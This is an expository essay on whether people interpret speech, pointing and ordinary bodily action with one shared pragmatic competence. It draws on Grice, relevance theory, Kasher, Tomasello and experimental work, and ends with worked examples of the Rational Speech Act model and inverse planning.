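# Inferring intent from words and from bodily action: one pragmatic ability or several, and what follows for AI systems

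## Speaker meaning, gesture and ordinary action

Pragmatics is the study of how listeners use context to work out what a speaker means. Most of its literature concerns language, but people also communicate by pointing, nodding, miming and looking. They also infer each other's purposes from actions that aren't meant to communicate anything, such as putting on a coat. Linguists, psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about whether a single mental ability underlies all of these inferences, and engineers who want a robot or a software assistant to understand its user face a version of the same problem.

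A diner who wants a bottle beside her neighbour can say "Pass me the bottle", point at it, or reach for it. Enrici, Adenzato and colleagues use the first two examples in *Intention Processing in Communication*, a brain-imaging study of how people understand such requests. They observe that in both cases the neighbour has to understand what the diner is trying to achieve as well as the content of her words or gesture.

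Anyone who knows English can explain what "Pass me the bottle" means without having seen the table. That is its sentence meaning, which doesn't specify which bottle the diner wants, or whether she wants it at once or after her neighbour has filled his own glass. Her speaker meaning is what she intends to communicate on this occasion. When she points at the bottle, convention contributes much less. Her extended finger indicates a direction, but she could be asking for the bottle, warning that it is about to fall, or identifying the wine they were discussing. Her neighbour can usually tell which she means.

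The reach is an instrumental action, one aimed at changing the world directly. If her arm were long enough, she could get the bottle with nobody else at the table. The sentence and the pointing are communicative actions, which work only if somebody understands them. The neighbour may well hand her the bottle when he sees her reach, but then he has worked out her goal without her telling him anything.

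### Grice's definition

The philosopher Paul Grice made this difference precise. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, began with two uses of the verb "mean". Spots mean measles, and nobody can add "but he hasn't got measles" without contradiction. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, yet the conductor may have made a mistake. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second non-natural, and he traced the second to what somebody intends. He used "utterance" for anything that might have non-natural meaning, gestures and drawings included. In the three-clause form that Sperber and Wilson (2015), in *Beyond Speaker's Meaning*, discuss, a person means something by an utterance when she intends:

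1. her audience to respond in a certain way, for example by forming a belief;
2. her audience to recognise that she intends this;
3. her audience to respond at least partly because of that recognition.

Grice added each clause to exclude a case that the earlier ones wrongly counted as speaker meaning. A man who leaves somebody else's handkerchief at a murder scene intends the detective to form a belief, but he means nothing by the handkerchief, since his plan depends on the detective not recognizing his intention. Grice added the second clause to exclude this case. When Herod presents Salome with the head of St John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead and to recognize that he intends this. Grice still did not want to say that Herod meant that John was dead, because the head is proof enough by itself.

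Showing Mr X a photograph of his wife with another man will make him suspicious whether or not he thinks anyone wanted him to see it. A drawing of the same scene will do so only if he takes it as an attempt to tell him something and not as a doodle, so only the drawing satisfies the third clause.

Several of Grice's examples involve no words or pictures. To get rid of a greedy visitor, Grice might throw a pound note out of the window, which works because the visitor is greedy, or point at the door, which works because the visitor recognizes that Grice wants him to leave. A policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving. From the start, Grice's definition of meaning covered bodily movement as well as speech, and it distinguished movements by how they achieve their effect rather than by their form.

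### Informative and communicative intentions

Relevance theory is the best-known attempt to turn Grice's analysis into a psychology of understanding. Its founders, Wilson and Sperber, distinguish two intentions a communicator has (*Relevance Theory*, 2004). The informative intention is to inform an audience of something, and the communicative intention is to inform the audience of that informative intention. A guest who quietly leaves his empty glass where the host will notice it has only the informative intention. He wants the host to conclude that he might like another drink, but gives no sign that he wants the host to conclude this. If he points to the glass, waves it or says "My glass is empty", he has both intentions.

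The communicative intention succeeds as soon as the audience recognises the informative intention, even if they don't believe what was communicated or do what was asked. If a neighbour understands the request for the bottle but ignores it, the communicative intention has still succeeded.

This account keeps Grice's first two clauses and drops the third. Sperber and Wilson argue that no sharp line separates showing someone a fact from meaning it. Suppose a woman is asked whether her leg is bandaged. If she lifts her long skirt just far enough to expose what could be the edge of a bandage, the questioner has to trust her a little. The higher she lifts it, the less trust he needs, until he can see for himself. Dropping the third clause also changes how many cases of pointing are classified. When Mary, asked the time, points to a clock that reads five, the clock supplies all the evidence. By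 Grice's third clause, she has not meant that it is five o'clock, but Sperber and Wilson hold that she has communicated it as definitely as if she had said so.

The two-layer account is more useful for studying gesture, because many gestures work by directing attention to things that are themselves evidence. Enrici and colleagues also use it, and add that a communicative intention always arises in an interaction with a partner, whereas a person can hold a belief, a desire or a private plan alone.

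Ostension is making it evident that one is trying to communicate. A guest who tells his host "My glass is empty" is being ostensive, and so is one who waves the empty glass at him. Wilson and Sperber point out that a host who merely happens to see the empty glass can infer that the guest might like a drink, but if the guest waves it, the host can generally infer that he would like one. By demanding attention, the guest implies that his message is worth the effort of working out. *Underdeterminacy without ostension* (Bonard, 2023) surveys the many competing definitions of ostension, and psychologists still debate which cues people use to detect it.

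Ostension alerts the audience to a message, which often goes beyond anything the communicator has said or shown. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she answers, "I have to work". She means that she is not going, which her sentence does not itself mean. Philosophers call such an unstated message an implicature. Grice gave a similar example involving the body, in which a man answers an invitation to play squash by displaying his bandaged leg. He means that he cannot play. The bandage alone is weak evidence for this, since it might be fake or cover a scratch. But he has offered it as his answer, so the other person considers what message would make it one.

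Listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker could have said but did not. Someone who says she has written a third of her paper implies that she has written only a third, because she would otherwise have claimed more.

Gestures can convey a narrower range of meanings than words. Pointing towards a table crowded with glasses, plates and ashtrays will not convey what "My glass is empty" conveys. But a gesture's vagueness can also suit the communicator. Sperber and Wilson describe a woman who opens a window by the sea and sniffs with obvious pleasure so that her companion will notice. She wants to share an impression that no sentence could fully convey.

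### Which movements carry a message

Bodily behaviour runs from gestures that serve only to communicate to actions that would go exactly the same way in private.

| Behaviour | Example | Does it carry a communicative intention? |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing | Extending a finger towards the bottle for a neighbour to see | Yes |
| Emblem (a gesture with a settled meaning that needs no speech) | Thumbs up | Yes, when one person makes it for another |
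| Iconic gesture (its form resembles what it depicts) | Miming a drink to invite someone to the bar | Yes |
| Gesture that accompanies speech | Pulling down an imaginary tree while describing how a man bent one | Yes, where the speaker offers it as part of the utterance; doubtful for movements she does not notice making |
| Instrumental action performed so as to be read | Reaching for the left-hand bottle in an exaggerated arc, so that a helper sees which one | Sometimes |
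| Instrumental action with no audience in mind | Changing a light bulb in order to read | No |

The communicative gestures give an observer different amounts of evidence. An emblem has a conventional meaning, but as with a word, the person using it can mean something else, as when a thumbs up over a burnt dinner is a joke. A guest who points at an empty glass shows that he wants the host to notice a fact the host could have noticed for himself. Miming a drink offers no such fact. The curled hand is not itself evidence of an invitation, and the other person looks for one only because he assumes the mime is worth interpreting.

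Gestures made during speech are harder to separate from the words, because speaker and listener treat the two as a unit. In *Pragmatics and Non-Verbal Communication*, Wharton describes a speaker who says "he bends it way back" while seeming to pull something down from the air in front of him towards his shoulder. The gesture shows a direction and a sweep that the words leave out.

Actions performed so that others can read them fall between gesture and plain action. Researchers call it sensorimotor communication when someone changes how she carries out a practical action to make her intention clear to a partner. The person who exaggerates her reach certainly has an informative intention. She has a communicative intention only if she also wants the helper to notice that she is exaggerating for his benefit, and often she may not care, as long as he moves the right bottle.

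An action that doesn't look like a gesture can also serve purely as a sign, and small children seem able to take it as one. In *Two-year-old children but not domestic dogs understand communicative intentions without language*, Moore, Mueller and colleagues hid a toy in one of two buckets for 61 two-year-olds. An experimenter then pulled a rope that lifted and shook the right bucket, without looking or leaning towards it. She pulled deliberately for some children, and for others she pretended to lose her balance and fall on the rope. She either caught the child's eye and smiled or looked down as if inspecting the rope. The children understood the deliberate pulls, and eye contact made no difference to their success. The setting helped them, because they had already practised the hiding game with points and arrows, and after every pull the experimenter looked up and asked whether they knew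 where the toy was. But the accidental pulls came with the same practice and the same question, so deliberateness was probably the cue.

Behaviour can inform people even when it isn't intended to communicate. Bonard's main example is spontaneous laughter. Studies of its sound distinguish little more than a louder, higher-pitched kind that goes with positive feelings and a softer kind that may go with amusement, contempt, fear or sadness. Yet listeners commonly know that a particular laugh expresses embarrassment, and what the person is embarrassed about. They must be inferring this from context, much as they infer an implicature, even though the person laughing didn't intend to communicate it.

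A yawn at the end of a party can have a different status depending on the host's intention, even if the movement is the same. If he yawns from tiredness, the yawn is a natural sign. If he fakes one and hopes that it passes for real, he has an informative intention but conceals it, like the man with the handkerchief, and guests who notice the pretence have discovered what he meant to hide. If he yawns enormously, looks at the clock and grins at his friends, he is communicating openly and wants them to recognise his intention. For Grice, only the primary intended effect belongs to what the host means. If he intends the guests to leave simply because they now believe he is tired, he has meant only that he is tired. If he intends them to leave because they see that he wants them to, he has asked them to go.

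A host may also want his guests to recognise the informative intention behind his yawn while everyone pretends not to. Strictly, he meets the two-layer definition of a communicative intention. Sperber and Wilson's fuller definition, as Bonard reports it, requires the informative intention to be mutually manifest, that is, evident to both sides as something they share, so a deniable yawn does not qualify. The scheme sorts yawns well enough, but only by what the host intends, which his guests have to infer.

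### Other minds and shared tasks

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people theory of mind. The standard measure for young children is the false belief task, in which a child predicts, for example, where a character will look for an object when the character is mistaken about its location. Recognising a communicative intention looks like a special case of this ability, since the listener attributes to the speaker an intention about the listener's own state of mind. But Bambini and Lecce (2025), in *At the heart of human communication*, warn against taking the connection for granted, and Sperber and Wilson (2002), in *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading*, assign comprehension to its own specialised mechanism. Intention reading matters equally in joint action, where people coordinate to bring about a result together, such as carrying a table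 through a door. Partners may talk, point or simply watch each other's hands. Passing a bottle across a dinner table is a small joint action that any of the diner's three behaviours can start.

Grice noticed that we interpret words and actions by similar reasoning. A man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump, and a man who puts a cigarette in his mouth and then a hand in his pocket is probably looking for a light. In both cases the observer asks which intention would fit the person's evident purpose. But the man at the fire chose his word so that others would understand him, and they can rely on that, whereas the smoker did not move in order to be understood. Wilson and Sperber accordingly hold that the ease with which an interpretation comes to mind counts in its favour only in ostensive communication.

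The question is therefore whether the neighbour at the table uses the same ability to understand the diner's sentence and her pointing, and whether he also uses it when she reaches for the bottle without speaking or signalling to him.

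## What "one shared competence" claims, and who disputes it

According to the narrow version of the hypothesis, people use one inferential ability to interpret both speech and communicative gesture. According to the wide version, they also use it to infer goals from instrumental action, such as the diner's silent reach. Several theorists accept the narrow version but reject the wide one. People might also interpret language with a different ability from the one they use for everything the body does, including gesture, in which case even the narrow version is false.

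### What two abilities can share

Researchers who call an ability "shared" may mean any of four things, and they don't always specify which.

The neighbour may face the same problem whether the diner speaks or gestures. In both cases he observes some behaviour in a context and must work out what the diner intends to communicate. A theorist can show this by analysing the task, without running an experiment. The analysis relies mostly on Grice's definition of meaning, which covers a wave of the hand as readily as a sentence.

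The neighbour may also solve the problem by the same procedure, meaning the same sequence of mental steps. This doesn't follow from the problem being the same, since one person can work out 12 times 15 while another remembers the answer. Kasher's *Modular Speech Act Theory* illustrates the difference with a computer that calculates the digits of pi. The mathematics that defines the right answer is independent of the program's flowchart, and the flowchart is independent of the chips. Evidence about procedure has to come from how long people take to answer, what slows them down and which mistakes they make. If the procedure is the same and hurried listeners forget what a speaker can and can't see, hurried observers should forget it too when she points.

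The brain could use the same procedure for words and gestures but run a separate copy for each. To find out whether the same brain systems handle both, researchers record activity while people interpret each medium, or study what brain damage and stimulation disrupt. Activity in the same region doesn't prove that the procedure is the same. Enrici, Bara and Adenzato (2019), in *Theory of Mind, pragmatics, and the brain*, link the medial prefrontal cortex to understanding communicative intentions, but acknowledge that parts of it also contribute to attention, coordinating several tasks and memory for past events.

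Finally, understanding speech and understanding gesture may depend on the same ability, so that people who are good at one are good at the other. To show this, researchers have to test the same people on both and control for anything else that could raise both scores, such as general intelligence. Shared brain systems don't guarantee such a correlation, because each task also requires other skills. Someone with a small vocabulary, for example, may read gestures well and still miss the point of a remark.

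Bambini and Lecce report that brain imaging links pragmatics and theory of mind more firmly than behavioural tests do. After controlling for age, intelligence and executive functions such as working memory, Gabbatore, Hilviu and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic comprehension and inferential ability*, found that people's inferential ability still predicted how well they understood communicative acts, but their theory of mind did not.

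### The argument for the narrow version

The argument has three premises:

1. To understand a communicative action, the audience has to recover an intention.
2. Any behaviour, verbal or bodily, can carry such an intention.
3. The evidence differs from one medium to another, but the reasoning from evidence to intention does not.

If all three claims are true, people use one inferential ability to interpret both speech and communicative gesture. The claims about intentions and behaviour establish only that speech and gesture pose the same problem. The claim about reasoning is needed to show that the same ability solves it.

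Bruno Bara, a psychologist at the University of Turin, based his theory of cognitive pragmatics on this line of thought. Enrici, Bara and Adenzato describe human communicative ability as specialised for expressing and recognising intentions, whether through language or other means. *A mentalist framework for linguistic and extralinguistic communication* describes communication as one person openly sharing certain mental states with another. On this view, sentences and gestures are two observable forms of the same kind of act. Tirassa (1999), working in the same tradition, concludes that a theory of communication belongs to the study of social action, not language. Bara and his colleagues expected sentences and gestures to engage the same intention-processing regions of the brain, and they report brain scans consistent with this.

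In *Origins of Human Communication* (2008), the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that language builds on abilities people already use when they point and mime. He bases this argument on order of appearance, holding that pointing and miming came before language in both human evolution and childhood. A one-year-old who points to show an adult where a lost object is already relies on what they both know and on the expectation that people communicate to be helpful.

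Heintz and Scott-Phillips (2022), in *Expression unleashed*, also put social cognition before language. They argue that the capacity to combine words into endless sentences can't explain why human expression is so varied, because much of it isn't linguistic. People nod, wink, paint and improvise gestures, such as a small hand movement to set a topic aside for later. A richer code also doesn't explain why it is safe for listeners to trust what is communicated. Animal signals are limited to a few topics, such as flowers for bees, on which sender and receiver both benefit on average, because receivers would otherwise evolve to ignore them. Heintz and Scott-Phillips propose that humans escaped this limit because they choose their partners, which makes it worthwhile to be cooperative and to interpret others on the assumption that they are too. In their view, one set of capacities for expressing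 and recognising informative intentions therefore serves every medium.

These arguments from origins are better evidence that understanding speech and understanding bodily action share a source than that they use the same procedure today. A child who learns to understand pointing first could still develop a separate, faster way of handling speech.

### Objections to the three premises

In *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations and models of pragmatic processing*, Katsos and Kissine (2025) accept that speakers have communicative intentions, but deny that listeners must always think about the speaker's mind to understand her. Their main evidence comes from a card game. The listener can see four cards, and a speaker who can see only three of them asks for "the card with pears". One card shows only pears, and another shows pears with other fruit. The request would normally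 suggest the card with only pears, but the speaker can't see that card, so a listener who keeps her view in mind should hand over the other one.

Children aged five to seven overwhelmingly chose the card that the speaker couldn't see, although they had all passed a false belief test and did reasonably well when they only had to remember what she could see. Most adults took her view into account, but 20 to 25 per cent of adult responses ignored it. In one experiment, adults succeeded 93 per cent of the time when they only had to take her view, and 75 per cent when they had to combine it with the inference about pears. In a pilot study in which the speaker typed her requests live and more politely, nearly all the adults took her view into account.

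Irony gave a similar result. Participants read about a student who told a friend by voicemail that her exam had gone smoothly. The participants knew it had gone badly, but the friend did not. When they had to decide quickly whether the friend would take the message as ironic, they tended to say he would.

Katsos and Kissine conclude that "implicature" and "irony" name relations between what a sentence means and what the speaker means by it. A listener can get from one to the other by several routes, depending on his age, whether he is autistic and the situation. Katsos and Kissine concede that a listener who picks the wrong card may have considered the speaker's knowledge and misjudged it. A listener can also ignore what a speaker can see without ignoring her intentions. Listeners in the card game still treated her words as a request and assumed that she had chosen them to be informative.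 The experiments give good reason to doubt that listeners always track a speaker's knowledge, but less reason to doubt that they attribute any intention to her. The game also had no version with gestures. If people interpret pointing by the same mixture of careful and shallow routes, a narrow version of the shared-competence claim, in which words and gestures share several procedures, could still be true.

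The limited range of gesture is a problem for the claim that any behaviour can carry a communicative intention. Languages have regular means of showing whether a speaker is asserting, asking or commanding. Kasher's working hypothesis is that syntax and intonation identify these basic speech acts, whereas an outstretched finger can serve for all of them. So the claim holds only in a weaker form, that any behaviour can carry some communicative intention given enough context. The narrow version needs only this weaker claim, because one ability can interpret two media even if one can express more than the other. But it leaves open how much the shared ability contributes to understanding a sentence.

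Linguists who assign some implicatures to grammar reject the premise about reasoning. Most listeners conclude from the sentence "Some authors used ChatGPT to write their paper" that not all of them did. The Gricean explanation is the same as for the woman who has written a third of her paper, with one more step. When the speaker doesn't say "all", the listener can infer only that she doesn't know that all of them did. He must also assume that she is well informed before he can conclude that not all of them did. Gennaro Chierchia and others propose instead that the grammar inserts a silent "only", so that the sentence itself means "only some". The listener then doesn't need to consider what the speaker knows, except perhaps to cancel this reading afterwards.

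Their best argument comes from words like "some" inside larger structures. "Every guest tasted some of the wines" can mean that each guest left at least one wine untasted. A listener who asks why the speaker didn't make the stronger claim that every guest tasted all of the wines learns only that at least one guest left a wine untasted. A silent "only" next to "some" directly gives the meaning that every guest did.

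A pointing gesture has no sentence structure that could contain a silent word. Yet if a host asks which of five glasses are dirty and a guest points to two, the host will probably conclude that the other three are clean. Some other process must produce that conclusion, and a defender of the narrow version can ask why the same process shouldn't also work for speech, though the sentence about the wines remains harder for her to explain.

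Kissine (2016), in *Pragmatics as Metacognitive Control*, divides pragmatic competence differently, into two parts. In the first, context sets the standard that an interpretation has to meet, and this doesn't depend on language. The second is the search for an interpretation, which on his account is specific to language and need not involve representing anybody's mental states. If he is right, the narrow version is true of only one of these parts.

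Neither the speed of comprehension nor its dependence on word order shows that the reasoning involved is linguistic, though both might suggest a process specific to language. In *Tracking minds in communication*, Rubio-Fernandez, Berke and Jara-Ettinger describe listeners who see two circles of different sizes and a small star. On hearing "the small", they look at the small circle before the noun arrives, because the speaker would not have needed the adjective to pick out the star. Which inferences listeners can make depends on whether their language puts adjectives before or after nouns, and pointing has no equivalent of this word order. Rubio-Fernandez and colleagues use such observations to argue that thinking about other minds pervades language from the first word, and they describe the process in terms borrowed from theories of planning.

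### Extending the claim to ordinary action

*Rationality and Pragmatics* gives the clearest reasons for the wide version. In it, Kasher tells of the car manufacturer Lord Nuffield, who dined at an Oxford college, went to collect his hat and asked how the porter knew whose it was. Asking the question and collecting the hat were both intentional acts, done for reasons, and Kasher applies one principle to both. Other things being equal, a rational agent who desires an end chooses the act that she believes will achieve it most effectively and at least cost.

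Grice explained implicature by maxims of conversation, such as being as informative as the exchange requires. Kasher derives these maxims from the general principle of rationality rather than from Grice's assumption that speakers cooperate. The maxim about informativeness follows almost directly, since saying too little fails to achieve the speaker's goal. The maxims about truthfulness and clarity need intermediate steps, such as a preference for means that guarantee a goal over means that only make it possible.

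The "least cost" clause also helps Kasher explain an apparent counterexample. In a Malagasy community that the anthropologist Elinor Keenan described, speakers deliberately give less information than seems called for. Kasher suggests that they are avoiding the cost of committing themselves. He adds that people interpret paintings by similar principles, which would be surprising if the principles were specific to language.

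Under Kasher's principle, the neighbour at the dinner table can ask of the sentence, the point and the reach alike which end it would have been the best and least effortful means to achieve. But Kasher doesn't extend the principle to every part of pragmatics. He attributes implicature to general reasoning, because any item of background knowledge may turn out to matter. For basic speech acts such as assertion, question and command, he proposes a separate module, a specialised mental system with its own principles. The evidence he offers is slight. In a preliminary analysis, patients with left-brain damage tended to do worse on tests of these acts than patients with right-brain damage.

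Interpreting words and interpreting actions could also follow the same principle of rationality without using the same procedure, as Kasher's own example of the computer implies. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke holds that infants start with separate systems, one for agents' goals and one for social partners. If she is right, any common procedure would have to come later.

### Why goal reading might not deliver speaker meaning

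Sperber and Wilson agree that understanding a speaker is a form of mind-reading, and they apply their account to all ostensive behaviour. *Linguistic Meaning, Communicated Meaning and Cognitive Pragmatics* includes facial and hand movements in the same domain, since listeners have to interpret them together with the words they accompany. However, Sperber and Wilson deny that the ability to read ordinary goals is enough to understand a speaker.

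On one common view, an observer infers a goal by working out which effect of the action the agent could have both predicted and wanted, and then assuming that she intended it. This works for the diner's reach, because she can foresee that her hand is about to close on the bottle and may well want it to.

Now suppose that Peter catches Mary's eye and taps the cover of a magazine that lists films. The tap does nothing useful in itself. Peter intends Mary to conclude that he wants to go out, and the effect he wants is for her to recognise that intention. She can't first identify the effect and then infer the intention from it, because she would have to know the intention to identify the effect.

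Mary could instead list the things Peter might want to tell her and choose the most likely. Sperber and Wilson reply that this would work only if she already had some idea of the gist. Otherwise, she may be unable to draw up the list, or it may include several equally plausible messages. Yet people routinely understand things they did not expect to hear.

Another account of goal reading is simulation, in which an observer imagines performing the action and works out what his intention would have been. This fails for a similar reason. One sentence can serve many purposes, so a listener would first have to supply the speaker's beliefs and preferences to identify her purpose by simulation.

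Sperber and Wilson also argue that a person has few actions open to her at any moment, and that most of these repeat earlier ones, whereas most sentences people utter are new. As they put it, "we can say so much more than we can do". They add that speaker meaning is layered, because a speaker intends her audience to recognise her intentions. They find it hard to believe that two-year-olds, who fail ordinary false belief tests, could handle these layers with only a general ability to explain behaviour.

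They propose a dedicated procedure instead, comparable to the way an infant infers what someone sees directly from where her eyes point. Openly asking for someone's attention implies that the message is worth attending to, so the audience can consider interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first that is relevant enough. If Peter asks whether John will loyally defend their department on the university council, and Mary answers "John is a soldier!", Peter thinks first of duty and team spirit and stops there. If he had asked what John does for a living, he would think first of the army. The procedure makes sense because a speaker who wants to be understood has reason to make the intended interpretation the easiest one to reach.

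A defender of the wide version can reply that this argument defines ordinary goals too narrowly, since people can predict and want a change in someone's beliefs like any other effect. Peter wants Mary to believe that he would like to go out, and he tries to achieve this by getting her to recognize his intention. She can therefore test a possible message by asking whether tapping the magazine would have been a sensible way to convey it. If he had wanted tea, tapping the teapot would have made more sense. This is inverse planning, inferring a goal by working out which one would make the action a sensible choice, where the possible goals include changing someone's beliefs. Formal models of communication turn the same idea into a calculation.

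The reply deals with the circularity, but Mary still needs a way to pick candidates from the unlimited number of messages Peter might have in mind. A defender of the wide version can borrow Sperber and Wilson's answer, that Mary starts with whatever comes to mind first. People presumably do this with ordinary actions too, since someone watching Grice's smoker doesn't consider everything a pocket might hold.

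The remaining dispute is whether the first interpretation that comes to mind is just a convenient place to start, or whether coming to mind first is also a reason to believe it. Sperber and Wilson hold that it is a reason, but only in communication. If they are right, observers should trust their first interpretation more when an action is plainly addressed to them than when they just happen to see it.

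Sperber and Wilson's supporting arguments are weaker. Pointing is no more novel a movement than reaching, so the argument from the novelty of sentences separates speech from gesture at least as much as it separates communication from action. They could answer that a simple point can still convey many different messages. The argument from two-year-olds doesn't specifically favour a dedicated module. Sperber and Wilson suppose that the assumption of relevance is built into the procedure, so the child never has to reason about it explicitly, but a general ability to read goals might take similar shortcuts.

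The positions differ in what they lead one to expect when researchers compare speech, communicative gesture and instrumental action.

| Position | Speech and communicative gesture | Communicative gesture and instrumental action | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bara's cognitive pragmatics | One competence; performance should match once perception and vocabulary are equal | Partly the same; communicative intentions need additional processing | A patient who understands intentions in only one medium, with perception and vocabulary intact |
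| Tomasello | One set of cooperative abilities, which appears first in pointing | Communication adds common ground and an expectation of helpfulness | Children who understand indirect remarks before they understand pointing |
| Kasher | The same reasoning for implicatures; a separate system for basic speech acts | The same principle of effective means at least cost | Implicatures that relevant background knowledge cannot affect |
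| Sperber and Wilson | The same dedicated procedure | Different procedures; ease of interpretation is evidence only in communication | Observers who trust their first interpretation equally for messages and plain actions |
| Grammatical view of some implicatures | Different for inferences such as "some but not all", which depend on sentence structure | No prediction | Gestures that produce the same inferences in the same detailed pattern, without sentence structure |
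| Katsos and Kissine | If their account extends to gesture, the situation and the listener should matter more than the medium | No prediction | Listeners who consult the speaker's knowledge at every age and in every situation |

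## A single model of inference for words, pointing and looking

Mary can test a guess about what Peter meant when he tapped the film magazine by asking whether the tap would have been a sensible way to convey that message. The rational speech act model quantifies this test. Linguists and psychologists built it for words, but its equations don't require the signal to be a word. They also closely resemble the equations of inverse planning, which other psychologists use to describe how people infer goals from ordinary movement.

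### From literal meaning to speaker meaning

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published the first version of the model in 2012. In it, a listener imagines a speaker, who in turn imagines a simpler listener. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the model with a small game. A speaker and a listener both see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of these in mind and may say only one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

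The simplest listener takes the word literally:

L₀(s | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) · P(s)

Here u is the utterance and s is a possible state of the world, which in this game means the object the speaker has in mind. L₀(s | u) is the probability the literal listener gives to s after hearing u. ⟦u⟧(s) equals 1 if u is true of s and 0 if it is false. P(s) is the prior, the probability of s before anyone speaks. ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, one calculates the right-hand side for every state and divides each result by the total. If all three objects are equally likely beforehand, the listener gives each blue object probability 1/2 after hearing "blue", and gives the circle probability 1 after hearing "circle".

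The speaker chooses her word with this listener in mind:

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α · U(u, s)), where U(u, s) = log L₀(s | u) − C(u)

U is the utility of the utterance, or how well it serves the speaker's purpose. Utility rises with the probability that the literal listener gives to the right object, and falls with C(u), the effort of producing the utterance. The exponential function, exp, turns utilities into positive weights. The rationality parameter α sets how reliably she picks the best option, and at high values she almost always does.

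With α = 1 and no difference in effort, each word's weight is the probability the literal listener gives to the object the speaker means. If she means the blue circle, "circle" has weight 1 and "blue" has weight 1/2, so she says "blue" a third of the time. If she means the blue square, "blue" and "square" both have weight 1/2, so she says "blue" half the time.

The pragmatic listener reasons backwards from her choice:

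L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) · P(s)

On hearing "blue", the listener compares the probability that a speaker would use the word for the blue square, 1/2, with the probability for the circle, 1/3. If he thought the two equally likely beforehand, he now gives the square a probability of 0.6 and the circle 0.4, because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". If he had thought the circle nine times as likely as the square, he would still favour the circle after hearing "blue", though slightly less strongly.

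Kasher derived Grice's maxims from a general principle of rationality, and similar tendencies follow from the speaker's equation. A false utterance gives the right state probability zero, so the speaker never chooses it. Among true utterances, she prefers those that fit fewer states and take less effort. Scontras and colleagues match these three tendencies to the maxims of truthfulness, informativeness and clarity.

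*Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) reviews the evidence from language. In games like the one with the blue shapes, participants divided 100 dollars in bets among the possible objects, and the model closely matched their average bets once the researchers measured the prior separately. In another experiment, a speaker said that some letters had cheques inside. Listeners interpreted her differently depending on whether she had opened all the letters, as the model predicted. When a speaker isn't sure of the facts, the model averages the utility of an utterance over the states she considers possible.

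Goodman and Frank acknowledge that the basic model can't produce readings in which "some" means "some but not all" inside a larger sentence, as in "Every guest tasted some of the wines." An extended model does better by having the listener infer the speaker's message and what she means by her words at the same time. But it still builds the meaning of the sentence from the meanings of its words, so it relies on a structure that pointing lacks.

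### Inferring goals from movement

Inverse planning starts from the assumption that people tend to take efficient routes to what they want. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, state the observer's inference as

P(g | a, e) ∝ P(a | g, e) · P(g | e)

where g is the agent's goal, a is the action she takes and e is the environment, including any obstacles. P(g | e) is the prior probability of the goal in that environment. P(a | g, e) is the probability that someone with that goal would act in that way:

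P(a | g, e) ∝ exp(β · Q(a, g, e))

Q is the value of the action for someone with that goal. It is the negative of the expected cost of reaching the goal by way of that action, so shorter routes have higher values. The parameter β has the same function as α. For a path of several steps, the observer updates the probabilities after each step.

Baker and colleagues tested the idea on 16 people, who watched a dot move through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to one goal. When the dot went round the wall instead, participants thought that goal less likely than when the wall was solid. Their judgement depended on what the dot could have done but did not, just as the interpretation of "blue" depends on the fact that the speaker did not say "circle".

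| | Rational speech act model | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer wants to know | The state the speaker has in mind (s) | The agent's goal (g) |
| What he observes | An utterance (u) | An action (a) |
| What he compares it with | Other things she could have said | Other things she could have done |
| What makes an option good | An accurate belief in the listener, at little effort | Reaching the goal, at little effort |
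| How reliably she picks the best option | α | β |

Both models use Bayesian inference to work out the intention behind a noisily rational choice. The observer estimates how likely the person's behavior would be under each possible intention, then combines these likelihoods with his prior. The models differ in the utility, which depends on getting the cup into her hand when a person is fetching one, and on changing somebody's beliefs when she is speaking.

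Other goals lie between these two, such as wanting another agent to succeed or fail. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to agents with such goals, for example one who wants another to get up a hill. *Inverse inverse planning* means choosing actions by what an observer will infer from them, and *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) applies it to animated characters. A diner also does this when she exaggerates her reach so that a helper can see which bottle she wants, and the speaker in the rational speech act model does it with words.

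The speaker's utility contains only the informative intention. It rewards her for bringing the listener to the right belief, but not for getting him to recognise that she intended this. The pragmatic listener assumes that the utterance is addressed to him. The equations therefore describe how a listener interprets something he already knows is a message.

### The two tables

The model needs little change when the signal is a movement. In a simple example, one table holds an object of kind A, and a second table holds another A and an object of kind B. The speaker stands between the tables, wants one of the objects and turns to the second table. The following figures illustrate the model and are not fitted to data. They assume that, before the turn, the speaker is equally likely to want an A or a B, and that turning either way takes the same effort.

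1. A literal listener who sees her turn to the first table is certain that she wants A. If she turns to the second, he gives A and B probability 1/2 each.
2. A speaker who wants B has to turn to the second table, so she does this with probability 1.
3. A speaker who wants A can turn either way. The first table has weight 1 and the second has weight (1/2)^α. With α = 1, she turns to the second table with probability (1/2) / (1 + 1/2) = 1/3.
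4. The pragmatic listener compares 1 for B with 1/3 for A. He gives B the probability 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

With α = 2, a speaker who wants A turns to the second table with probability 1/5, and the listener's probability for B rises to 5/6.

If a screen hides the first table from the speaker, she will turn to the second whichever object she wants. The turn is equally likely under either intention, so the listener's probability for each stays at 1/2. The same holds if something spins her round against her will, because she didn't choose to turn. The model by Baker and colleagues doesn't cover the screen example, since it assumes that the agent can see everything. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a more general equation, in which the agent acts on what she believes and the observer infers her beliefs and her goal together.

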